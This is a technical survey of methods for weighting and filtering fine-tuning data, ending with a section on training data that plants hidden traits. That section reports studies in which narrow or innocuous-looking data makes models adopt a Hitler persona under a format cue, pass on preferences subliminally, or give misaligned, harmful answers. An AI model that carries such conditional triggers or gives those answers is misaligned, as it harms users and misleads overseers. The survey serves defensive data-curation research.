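Part of the gain with BigCode on MBPP+ comes from a different learning rate. The table compares ordinary SFT at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ with TailSFT at 2 × 10⁻⁵. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, ordinary SFT solves 76.7 per cent of the problems at least once, which halves TailSFT's lead. At 1 × 10⁻⁵ it solves 79.5 per cent, more than TailSFT, although its single-attempt accuracy drops to 47.5 per cent. The reinforcement learning runs with the largest gain started from the same two models, so that gain may have the same cause. The "seeds" behind the coding scores are repeated rounds of sampling, so the reported spreads are weak evidence of how much results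 vary between training runs.

Skipping more examples is not always better. With BigCode at the middle learning rate, skipping half of every batch lowered single-attempt accuracy on MBPP+ by 5.4 points and raised the share of problems solved at least once by only 1.2 points.

A developer can check in advance whether TailSFT is likely to help, using the base model and one ordinary SFT run. For each problem that the base model sometimes solves, the developer estimates the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts before and after SFT, then totals the losses and gains separately. The losses exceeded the gains in 11 of the 18 pairs. TailSFT improved the success rate on these problems in ten of those 11 pairs and left it about the same in the other.

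### The danger on dirty data

These coding datasets were unusually clean. Malladi and colleagues, for instance, kept only the OpenCodeInstruct answers that had passed all their tests. Suppose 5 per cent of the examples in a less carefully filtered pool are bad. If TailSFT skips half of each batch but none of the bad examples, 10 per cent of the remaining examples are bad.

This is a worst case, but random errors could come close to it early in training. Other examples don't help the model predict a random error, so the loss on it falls slowly and TailSFT keeps it. Flattery follows a pattern, so the loss on it may fall quickly enough for TailSFT to skip it.

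Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, show how badly favouring high-loss examples can fail. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by scoring the examples in each large batch and training only on the top tenth. In a second test, they replaced 10 per cent of the labels at random. The table gives final accuracy.

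| Examples used | Original labels | 10% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87% | 85% |
| Highest loss | 90% | 28% |
| Largest gap to a reference model (RHO-LOSS) | 91% | 91% |

With the original labels, training on the tenth of examples with the highest losses beat training on a random selection. With random labels mixed in, the same method ruined the model, because wrong labels could fill nearly the whole selected tenth. A rule that skips a quarter of each batch would do much less damage, but it would still favor mislabeled examples.

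### Comparing the loss with a reference model

RHO-LOSS, the method in the last row, subtracts a second loss from the current one:

score = current model's loss − reference model's loss.

The reference model was trained on separate data. If it also assigns an answer low probability, that data contains little that helps predict the answer.

| Example | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
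| Garbled text | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Hard example | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Example already learned | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The model can learn much from the hard example but little from the garbled text. TailSFT also subtracts a reference loss, but it computes that loss with the model before fine-tuning. If the garbled text's loss was 4.1 before fine-tuning, it has barely fallen, so TailSFT would keep training on that text.

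The score follows from Bayes' rule. Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, H the held-out answers and e a new example. Then

log p(H | D, e) − log p(H | D) = log p(e | D, H) − log p(e | D).

The left side is how much training on e would help the model predict the held-out answers. The right side is how much training on the held-out answers would help it predict e, which equals the current loss on e minus the loss on e of a model trained on both D and H. To save compute, Mindermann and colleagues use a reference model trained only on H, so they calculate each reference loss once.

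The reference model can be much weaker than the model in training. On Clothing-1M, about a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web, a reference model with 62 per cent accuracy helped a larger model reach 72 per cent, compared with 70 per cent when examples were chosen at random. A developer without spare data can split the pool in two, train a reference model on each half, and use each one to score the half it wasn't trained on.

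The held-out data in these experiments contained the same kinds of errors as the training data. This does no harm when the errors are random, but a reference model can learn a repeated error. Suppose a flattering answer has a current loss of 1.2. A reference trained on unchecked data from the same pool may have learned to flatter and give the answer a loss of 0.8, which makes it appear worth training on. A reference trained on checked examples might give it 1.3, which would not. For a chat pool, the reference should therefore train on enough checked examples to change how it answers. A few hundred may leave it almost identical to the base model.

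Checked data must also cover the subject. If it contains nothing about *Middlemarch*, an answer naming the true author and one naming a false author may both have a high reference loss, so the score cannot be used to separate them. This problem affects rare but useful material most. When Mindermann and colleagues built an image set in which 20 of 100 classes supplied most of the data, RHO-LOSS selected the rarer classes somewhat less often than random selection did. Similarly, a few good Welsh answers in a chat pool could be filtered out unless the checked set includes some Welsh.

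There is little evidence on text. On two small classification tasks, RHO-LOSS reached 92 per cent accuracy for sentiment and 80 per cent for grammar, compared with 90 and 76 per cent for random selection. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) adapts the method to language models using a small reference model, but applies it to pretraining text rather than chat answers.

### Watching the loss over several passes

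A developer without a reference model can record how the model's predictions change over repeated passes through the pool. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compared a model's predictions with the given labels throughout training. The predictions usually matched the labels of easy, correctly labelled images, sometimes matched those of hard but correctly labelled images, and mostly kept disagreeing with those of mislabelled images. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes, could not reliably separate the hard images from the mislabelled ones by itself.

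Loss is less useful for telling hard examples from bad ones when a model is large enough to memorise wrong answers, because its loss on them can become as low as on a hard example it has learned to solve. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, trained a 250-million-parameter model on school science questions with mostly wrong labels. Its accuracy fell from 42.3 per cent after 200 steps to 40.1 per cent after 1,000, which they attribute to memorisation of the wrong labels.

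Chat training makes so few passes over the data that each example has few losses to compare, and later ones may already reflect memorisation. The most useful loss is probably the one recorded just before the model first trains on an example, when it has learned from similar examples but not from this one. The model has had more training by the time it reaches examples late in the first pass, so the developer should compare losses recorded at about the same time. Scoring each half of the pool with a model trained on the other half avoids both memorisation and these timing differences, but requires extra training.

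### Using the annotator's record

An improbable label from a careful annotator is more likely to be a lesson than the same label from a careless one. REALM estimates each annotator's reliability, β, during training. For a question with K possible labels, it models the label an annotator gives as

P(label) = β × p + (1 − β) / K,

where p is the model's probability for that label. A β of 1 means that the annotator's labels follow the model's prediction, and a β of 0 means random guessing. Training adjusts β together with the model. If someone's labels keep disagreeing with what the model has learned from everyone else, a lower β explains them better.

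This multiplies the ordinary gradient towards a label by βp / (βp + (1 − β)/K), where p is the probability the model gives the label and K is the number of options. With four options and a p of 0.05, the factor is 0.64 if β is 0.9, but only 0.02 if β is 0.1. Loss-based rules have to treat these two labels alike because their loss is the same.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on comments that crowd workers had labelled as personal attacks or not. With one label per comment, accuracy rose from 84.7 to 92.4 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent after training on the true labels. The test favours the method because the labels came from the 150 most reliable workers and the 150 least reliable. On a dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, accuracy rose only from 62.1 to 62.5 per cent.

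REALM requires a record of who gave each label and works only with a fixed set of labels, so it cannot score free-form chat answers. The largest model tested had 780 million parameters. REALM also estimates reliability poorly when there are only two labels. When each simulated annotator made errors in a fixed pattern, the average gain for the mid-sized model fell from 10.5 to 5.1 points. Since each annotator has a single β per task, a specialist who answers only the hardest questions could look unreliable. For chat data, a developer can still record who or what wrote each answer and use the audit's error rate for that writer to decide how far to trust a high loss.

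### Choosing a direction

Whether to give improbable tokens less weight depends partly on how much the model already knows. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared training objectives across eight base models and 27 benchmarks. Giving improbable tokens less weight worked better than the ordinary loss where the model was already strong and worse where it was weak, with no consistent winner in between. A likely reason is that a strong model has less left to learn, so a larger share of the tokens to which it gives low probability are errors or unusual wording.

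The audit shows whether a pool's high-loss examples are mostly hard or mostly bad. After the warm-up, the developer ranks the labelled examples by loss and counts the bad ones near the top. If the count is small, the developer labels another hundred high-loss examples. In the invented pool, 42.5 per cent of the highest-loss tenth is bad. Doubling the weight of that tenth would raise the bad examples' share of the total weight from 10 to 13 per cent, while skipping it could remove most of the hard examples. Once simple rules have removed the broken text, only 21 per cent of the group is bad.

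The table gives a rule of thumb for what to do next.

| High-loss examples in the audit | Training goal | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly bad | Any | Skip or repair them |
| A mixture | Any | Keep all weights at 1, or rank by the gap to a reference model |
| Nearly all good | New facts or skills | Use the ordinary loss, and test modest extra weight for high losses |
| Nearly all good | Reinforcement learning next | Test TailSFT with a small skipped fraction |

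The right way to treat high-loss examples can differ between sources in the same pool. Code that has passed independent tests may suit TailSFT, while forum answers with many errors need skipping or repair. Ranking losses within each source keeps one source's difficulty from determining how the rule treats examples from another.

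## Weighting examples by agreement with a trusted set

Loss alone doesn't show whether learning an answer would improve the model. A developer can test this more directly with a trusted set, a small collection of examples checked to be good and typical of the intended use. An example gets weight if a training step on it would lower the model's loss on the trusted set, and no weight if the step would raise it. Trying every step separately would take far too long, but the developer can use gradients to estimate each step's effect.

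### Deriving the rule

Let V(θ) be the average loss on the trusted set, g_V its gradient, and gᵢ the gradient of the loss on training example i. Each gradient is a list with one number per parameter. A plain training step with learning rate η changes the parameters to

θ′ = θ − η Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ.

If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the new trusted loss:

V(θ′) ≈ V(θ) − η Σᵢ wᵢ ⟨g_V, gᵢ⟩.

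The inner product ⟨g_V, gᵢ⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. When it is positive, training on example i lowers the trusted loss. For example, a model might have two parameters, a trusted gradient of (1, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Example | Gradient | Inner product | Change in trusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | −0.2 |
| B | (−1, 2) | −1 | +0.1 |
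| C | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | −0.05 |

In principle, this score can detect faults that don't raise the loss. For example, a flattering answer often has a low loss, but training on it should make the trusted answers less likely if those answers politely correct mistaken users. False claims are harder to detect, because trusted examples about other subjects give little indication of whether a claim is true.

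### From image labels to chat data

In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) use the inner product to weight examples when training image classifiers. At every step, their method computes the inner product for each example in the batch, sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. In the example above, A gets a weight of 0.8, B gets 0 and C gets 0.2. They rule out negative weights because training a model away from an answer can make the model unstable.

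To test the rule, they mislabelled 40 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In one condition, they chose the wrong labels at random and used a trusted set of 1,000 images. In the other, they gave all the mislabelled images the same label and used a trusted set of ten images per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, random labels | CIFAR-100, random labels | CIFAR-10, one wrong class | CIFAR-100, one wrong class |
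|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Ordinary training, then the trusted set | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Gradient agreement | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

Random weights did almost as well as gradient agreement in the first column, so most of that gain did not come from the trusted set. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights stop the model from memorising noise. When the errors followed a pattern, random weights helped much less, but fine-tuning on the trusted images afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy. Any test of gradient agreement should include both random weights and fine-tuning on the trusted set for comparison.

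*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) uses the trusted set to learn a curve that turns an example's loss into a weight between 0 and 1. The weight for a given loss rises if the gradients of examples with that loss tend to agree with the gradient on the trusted set. The learned curves gave more weight to high-loss examples when some classes were rare, and to low-loss examples when many labels were wrong. The method can therefore learn which to favour, which a developer would otherwise have to decide from an audit. However, like other loss-based rules, it gives two examples with the same loss the same weight, even if only one is correct.

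In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) adapted gradient agreement to instruction tuning as an offline filter. They first fine-tuned a model on a random 5 per cent of the pool for four passes, saving a copy after each. This warm-up avoids a circular problem because an example's gradient depends on the model, which depends on the examples used to train it. They then summed each example's agreement with the trusted set over the four copies and kept the 5 per cent of examples with the highest totals.

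Plain inner products heavily favoured short answers, because an answer's gradient is an average over its tokens and tends to be smaller for long answers. The resulting models were markedly worse, so LESS uses cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the sizes of both gradients so that only their directions matter. In the two-parameter example, A's cosine is 0.89 and C's is 0.45.

LESS used tiny trusted sets, with nine examples for a test in nine languages, 69 for 23 reasoning tasks and 285 for 57 academic subjects. Training on the selected 5 per cent often beat training on the whole pool of about 270,000 examples. In Ivison and colleagues' later comparison, LESS beat balanced random selection but lost to RDS+, which compares internal states instead of gradients.

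An offline selection can go out of date. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* points out that developers must rerun the whole pipeline whenever the model or task changes. *GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead selects examples at every training step, adding them to the batch one at a time and accounting for those already chosen. In 2026, *OPUS* brought step-by-step selection to pretraining, estimating each example's effect on a high-quality reference set.

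### Why single scores are not enough

Training combines the gradients of all the examples in a batch, so the best batch isn't necessarily the one with the highest individual scores. In the example above, the target is (1, 0). With a weight of 0.4, A alone gives (0.8, 0.4), which is as close as A can get. C scores only a quarter as much as A, but its second entry cancels A's:

0.4 × (2, 1) + 0.4 × (0.5, −1) = (1, 0).

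Suppose the batch also contains D, an exact copy of A, and the developer keeps the two highest-scoring examples, A and D. No weighting of these two can get closer to the target than A alone. Selecting examples by their individual scores can therefore keep near-copies and leave out examples that would correct the batch's overall direction. *Utility-Diversity Aware Online Batch Selection for LLM Supervised Fine-tuning* (2025) also criticises online methods that rank examples by usefulness alone.

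### Filter-then-Weight

Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-then-Weight*, choose weights for the whole batch at once. They look for weights that minimise

‖t − Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ², with every wᵢ ≥ 0,

where t is the trusted gradient after a correction described below. The first term measures how far the combined gradient is from the target. The second, whose strength is λ, keeps a few examples from getting enormous weights.

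The method first chooses the examples and then sets their weights. To choose them, it repeatedly takes the example whose gradient has the highest inner product with the remaining target, then subtracts that gradient from the target. With a target of (1, 0), it takes A first, which leaves (−1, −1). The inner products with this remainder are 0.5 for C, −1 for B and −3 for D, so it takes C next and avoids D, the copy of A. It then solves the equation above for A and C alone, which is a standard non-negative least squares problem. With λ near zero, both get a weight of 0.4.

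Without the limit wᵢ ≥ 0, weights of 0.4 for A and −0.2 for B would also match the target exactly, but the negative weight would train the model away from B's answer. When Wang and colleagues allowed negative weights, training diverged within a few hundred steps.

The correction accounts for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. This scaling can change whether an example helps. Suppose the trusted gradient is (1, 1) and an example's gradient is (2, −1). Their inner product is 1, so a plain gradient step on the example lowers the trusted loss. If Adam scales the first parameter's update by 0.1 and the second's by 1, the inner product becomes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the step raises the loss. Adam's scaling depends slightly on the examples chosen, so the method takes the scaling from the previous step and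 applies it to the trusted gradient.

The experiments used a pool of about 270,000 examples from the same four collections as LESS. At each step, the method chose a quarter of the candidates, and training stopped after 5 per cent of the pool. The table gives final scores for two small models on MMLU and on TyDiQA, a multilingual reading-comprehension test.

| Method | MMLU, Llama 1B | MMLU, Qwen 0.6B | TyDiQA, Llama 1B | TyDiQA, Qwen 0.6B |
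|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.1 | 45.9 | 12.7 | 20.9 |
| No selection | 28.7 | 46.6 | 38.7 | 41.1 |
| LESS, adapted to run online | 29.7 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 43.6 |
| GREATS | 29.6 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 42.7 |
| GRAD-MATCH | 28.8 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 43.1 |
| Filter-then-Weight | 30.9 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 44.8 |

Filter-then-Weight had the highest score in three of the four columns, but its leads over the next best method were only 1.2 to 1.5 points. On TyDiQA with the Llama model, its standard deviation was 2.7 points. GRAD-MATCH, an earlier method that recalculates all the weights after adding each example, did worse than LESS throughout. The team attributes this to GRAD-MATCH fitting random noise in the gradients.

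The comparison does not include a random subset of the same size. The trusted examples also came from the same tasks as the test, so the gains may come from finding relevant examples rather than from avoiding bad ones.

The ablations used the Llama model on TyDiQA.

| Choice of examples | Adam correction | Learned weights | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest individual scores | No | No | 47.0 | 47.0 |
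| Highest individual scores | Yes | No | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| Highest individual scores | Yes | Yes | 48.7 | 45.1 |
| Greedy | No | Yes | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| Greedy | Yes | Yes | 48.9 | 48.7 |

When the method chose examples by individual score, learned weights raised the model's best score but lowered its final score. Greedy choice seems to prevent that decline. Wang and colleagues conclude that both stages are necessary, but no run used equal weights with both greedy choice and the Adam correction, so the ablations don't show what the weights add to the full method. Without the Adam correction, the standard deviation between runs was over 5 points.

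### Doing without a trusted set

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, consider a developer who has no trusted set and wants to fine-tune a model without making it forget other skills. They replace gradient agreement with a score that needs only two losses:

score = −λ × (loss before fine-tuning) + (1 − λ) × (current loss).

Here λ falls from 1 to 0 during training. Early on, examples that the pretrained model already predicted well get the most weight, which protects its existing skills. Later, the weight moves to examples the model still predicts badly. A second term gives extra weight to examples whose internal representations differ from the others, and a third keeps the weights from becoming too unequal.

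On 1,020 flower photographs, this score had a rank correlation of 0.83 with scores calculated from gradients on a validation set. The team also trained language models on worked mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics and general ability. They measured general ability as the average of common-sense, academic and coding scores.

| Model | General, SFT | General, DRIVE | Mathematics, SFT | Mathematics, DRIVE |
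|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 42.5 | 47.6 | 63.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 46.0 | 50.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.5 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 77.0 |

DRIVE prevented most of the forgetting with little loss in mathematics. Its average score across the two abilities was 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than that of the best alternative over five runs. In a single-run check with the 8-billion-parameter model, shuffling the scores among the examples lowered this average from 67.3 to 65.1. Ordinary SFT averaged 63.2, so roughly half of DRIVE's gain over it did not depend on which example got which score.

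These tests measure forgetting, not resistance to bad answers. DRIVE would give a high weight to a wrong answer to which the model still assigns low probability late in training, as would other rules that favour high losses. DRIVE is therefore better suited to data that the developer has already cleaned.

*Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* also avoids a trusted set, on the grounds that LESS depends too heavily on examples of a particular task. It attaches five small sets of trainable weights to GPT-2 and favours examples whose gradients shrink by a similar amount in all five between the first and second passes. In 19 of 24 comparisons by an LLM judge, models trained on its selections matched or beat those trained on random subsets and on a rival filter's selections. But a shrinking gradient shows only that an example is easy to learn, so the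 method could also favour low-quality examples that are easy to learn, such as flattering responses.

### Seven methods under one protocol

Published gains are hard to compare because each team tests its own method with its own settings. Liang and colleagues used their DataFlex framework to run seven methods on the same 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5. LESS and NICE, both gradient methods, took their trusted examples from the MMLU validation questions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the MMLU test questions.

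| Method | What it uses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | – | 39.4 | 31.9 |
| Random selection | – | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| LESS, run online | Gradients | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| NICE | Gradients | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| Selection by loss | Loss | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| Selection by change in loss | Loss | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Weights from loss | Loss | 42.9 | 45.3 |
| TSDS | Similarity of texts | 42.9 | 34.5 |
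| NEAR | Similarity of texts | 41.9 | 34.4 |

With the Mistral model, LESS beat random selection by 5.9 points, the strongest result here for gradient agreement. With the Llama model, it beat training on everything by 13.1 points but random selection by only 1.9. Random selection doesn't improve the quality of the examples, so the other 11.2 points probably come from a difference in how the runs were set up. Both models' scores also seem low. Liu and colleagues measured 56.5 per cent on MMLU for the same Llama model before any fine-tuning, though the two teams may have asked the questions differently.

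Results for the larger models are inconclusive. LESS raised the MMLU score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 70.2 to 72.7 per cent, but three methods that do not compare gradients reached 72.4 to 72.6, and Liang and colleagues report no random baseline for that model. They ran each experiment once and describe small differences as preliminary.

### When the trusted set misleads

A narrow trusted set reduces the weight of examples that teach skills it doesn't cover. Liang and colleagues also tested the Mistral model on other benchmarks, presumably with the same MMLU questions as the trusted set. LESS beat random selection on science questions, by 57.8 to 55.0 per cent on the harder set. On competition mathematics, the model trained on data selected by LESS scored 12.2 per cent, compared with 15.8 for random selection and 12.8 before any training.

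In the invented pool of 100,000 examples, suppose the trusted set covers the skills in 60,000 of the 90,000 good examples, and gradient agreement gives zero weight to 70 per cent of the bad examples, 5 per cent of the covered good ones and half of the uncovered good ones. The share of bad examples falls from 10 to 4 per cent, but the share of good examples for uncovered skills also falls, from 30 to 20 per cent.

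LESS partly solves this problem by dividing the trusted set into subtasks and using each example's highest agreement with any of them. An example that helps only with Finnish then isn't penalised for doing nothing for the other eight languages. This doesn't help skills with no trusted examples. For those, the developer can average every computed weight with 1, so that no example falls below 0.5. In the invented pool, this would restore uncovered skills to 26 per cent of the total weight but raise the bad share to 7.4 per cent.

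Bad examples in the trusted set can make the method favour the behaviour it is meant to remove. Suppose a flattering example has an average inner product of 2 with flattering trusted examples and −0.1 with all others. If the trusted set contains no flattery, the average is −0.1 and the example gets no weight. If a tenth of the trusted set is flattering, the average is 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.11, and training favours flattery. Ren and colleagues argue that some trusted standard is unavoidable when the data could be biased in several ways, because otherwise nothing defines which examples are wrong. The main protection is therefore to label the trusted set carefully.

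A small trusted set can be enough for a simple task. On CIFAR-10 with some images mislabelled as a single class, Ren and colleagues lost only about 2 per cent of accuracy when they cut the trusted set to 15 images, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Chat answers vary far more than ten classes of image, so a general assistant needs a larger trusted set. If that set grows to thousands of examples, fine-tuning on it directly may work as well as using it to weight other data. In the image test, fine-tuning matched weighting at about 1,000 trusted images.

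The scores are also noisy, because most methods estimate the trusted gradient from a few examples at each step. Suppose a training example's inner products with individual trusted examples average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. An average over 16 trusted examples, the number Wang and colleagues used for the Llama model, has the correct sign about 66 per cent of the time. With 400, this rises to 98 per cent. A developer can reduce the noise by using more trusted examples per step or by averaging the scores over several saved copies of the model, as LESS does. Compressing the gradients to save memory adds more noise. In the Filter-then-Weight experiments, the best MMLU score rose from 30.0 to 31.2 per cent when the compressed gradients had 256 numbers instead of 32.

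The derivation also covers only one training step. A hard example that teaches a new method may not lower the loss on the trusted set until the model has trained on several like it, so it could get too little weight early on.

### Building and holding out the trusted set

The good examples from the audit are a natural starting point, but the developer needs some of the audit labels to judge the result. A few hundred trusted examples, chosen as follows, seem a reasonable first attempt for a chat model:

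1. List the skills, languages and answer lengths that the finished model needs, and collect perhaps 20 to 50 examples of each. Include hard examples, requests the model should refuse, and conversations in which a good answer disagrees with the user.
2. Have two people check every answer as in the audit, and replace any answer they dispute. An error here affects the weight of every training example.
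3. Set aside a second checked set for choosing settings such as the learning rate and the minimum weight, and a third for the final test. The trusted loss is not a fair measure of success, because the method chooses weights to lower it.
4. Remove near-copies across the three sets and between each set and the pool. Keep all the examples from one conversation or document in the same set.

Before a full run, the developer can check the agreement scores on the labelled audit examples that are not in the trusted set. As with loss truncation, the developer counts the bad examples in the lowest-scoring tenth. Looking at the lowest-scoring good examples will often reveal a skill missing from the trusted set.

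The full comparison should include a run with random weights of the same spread and an ordinary run that ends with a short pass over the trusted set. Logging the average weight for each source and skill during training shows whether any of them is losing nearly all its weight. If a skill is, adding trusted examples of it is safer than raising its weight by hand, which would also raise the weight of its bad examples.

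## Harmful data that looks good one example at a time

A filter that judges examples one at a time can remove only faults visible in a single example. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use a dataset in which ninety answers match facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and about 3,000 others are ordinary. No single answer is objectionable, but GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on this data gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the question used the same answer format as the ninety.

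### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it, an effect they named subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves, say, owls.
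2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter drops every answer that is not a correctly formatted list of numbers.
4. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher that had no such prompt.

The effect can be very large, but it is inconsistent. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Donald Trump, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. Numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers made the same model less likely to name those animals, and another model, Ministral, hardly changed. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from the control numbers, so a filter for odd numbers would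 probably have found nothing.

The effect also occurs in ordinary text, which is what chat data consists of. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on faithful paraphrases that had passed strict content checks. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new tasks, even after both rules and an LLM judge had removed references to the animal. In the summarising task, a love of whales transferred almost every time, but a love of giraffes never did.

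Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their tests on open models, transfer was strongest when this added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One group of student models named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent before training.

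That is only partly reassuring, because many developers use LoRA and most products keep the same system prompt in training and in use. The original experiments also found stronger and steadier transfer in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public. Most of the evidence concerns teachers and students that share a base model, and results across different models are mixed. A developer who generates training answers with an earlier version of the same model should therefore test that version for unwanted habits first, since reading its answers may not reveal them.

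### Narrow faults with broad effects

Emergent misalignment starts from training answers that are faulty in one narrow way. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws without warning about them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

In OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended this to wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on every set of wrong advice produced such answers. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more of them than absurdly wrong advice, and subtle errors are also the most likely to get past a filter.

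Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used a dataset whose creators had already removed overtly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged. After training on 5,400 of the remaining bad answers about medicine, law or security, four open models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time. After training on good answers from the same fields, they did so at most 0.4 per cent of the time.

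The share of bad answers needed to cause misalignment depends on the data and on the test. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the answers were wrong in the health data, but it took 75 per cent in the code data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary chat and asked the same questions with and without a system prompt that requested the answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

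| Model | Insecure code in the data | Plain questions | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The ordinary chat had only confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the bad data. Some remained even when insecure code made up just 5 per cent of the training data. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a recipe collection in which a fifth of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes, it gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) likewise found that adding ordinary chat reduced misalignment without eliminating it.

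So no share of harmful examples is known to be safe. How the faults cluster may matter as much as how many there are. In the earlier pool, where source B held most of the bad examples, B's format or subject could become such a cue, and a general test of the finished model would miss it.

Two findings suggest that ordinary pools are less dangerous than these experiments imply. Vetter and colleagues found that training models on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, whereas training them on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. Some of the measured misalignment may also be a general effect of training on unusual data, harmful or not. *Position* (2026) reports 4.5 per cent misaligned answers after training on crude but harmless preferences, close to the 4.0 per cent that an earlier study found after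 training on malicious code. Low rates therefore mean little without a control trained on odd but harmless data, though rates of 17 to 35 per cent are harder to explain this way.

### Scoring data by its effect on a trait

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading text, can reveal a trait that isn't obvious from the words. Anthropic's 2025 work screens training data using persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as flattery.

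*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives a typical recipe for finding one. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with an instruction to show the trait and once with an instruction to avoid it. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers keep the pairs S in which the first answer scores at least 50 and the second less than 50. At a chosen layer of the network, they average the activations over each answer's tokens, giving Pᵢ for the first answer and Nᵢ for the second. The vector is the average difference:

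v = (1 / |S|) Σᵢ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ).

To score a training example with instruction x and answer y, the developer

1. runs the model on x and y, and averages the activations over the answer to get a(x, y);
2. has the model write its own answer, ŷ, to the same instruction, and computes a(x, ŷ) in the same way;
3. measures how far the difference between them points along the vector:

score = (a(x, y) − a(x, ŷ)) · v / ‖v‖.

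Suppose the activations have two dimensions and v / ‖v‖ is (0.6, 0.8). If the dataset's answer has activations of (2, 3) and the model's own answer has activations of (1, 2), their projections are 3.6 and 2.2, and the score is the difference, 1.4. Training on this answer should move the model towards the trait. Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer matters because some instructions, such as a request for a birthday toast, call for warm praise from any model.

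The average score over a dataset can reveal a shift too small to detect in any single score. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, an average shift of 0.2 is undetectable in one example. Over 10,000 examples, the average has a standard error of 0.02, so the same shift is ten times the standard error. The Anthropic team reports that this average predicts how much fine-tuning will change a trait, and that an LLM judge passes some of the high-scoring examples.

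The next table shows what each kind of score should find, given how it works and the results in earlier sections.

| Data | Reward score | Loss | Activation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken text | Low, so caught | High, so caught | Unreliable |
| One false date | Often missed | Often missed | Missed |
| Mild flattery | Often favoured | Low, so missed | Caught if the model flatters less |
| Subtly harmful advice | Often missed | Often missed | May show a shift in character |
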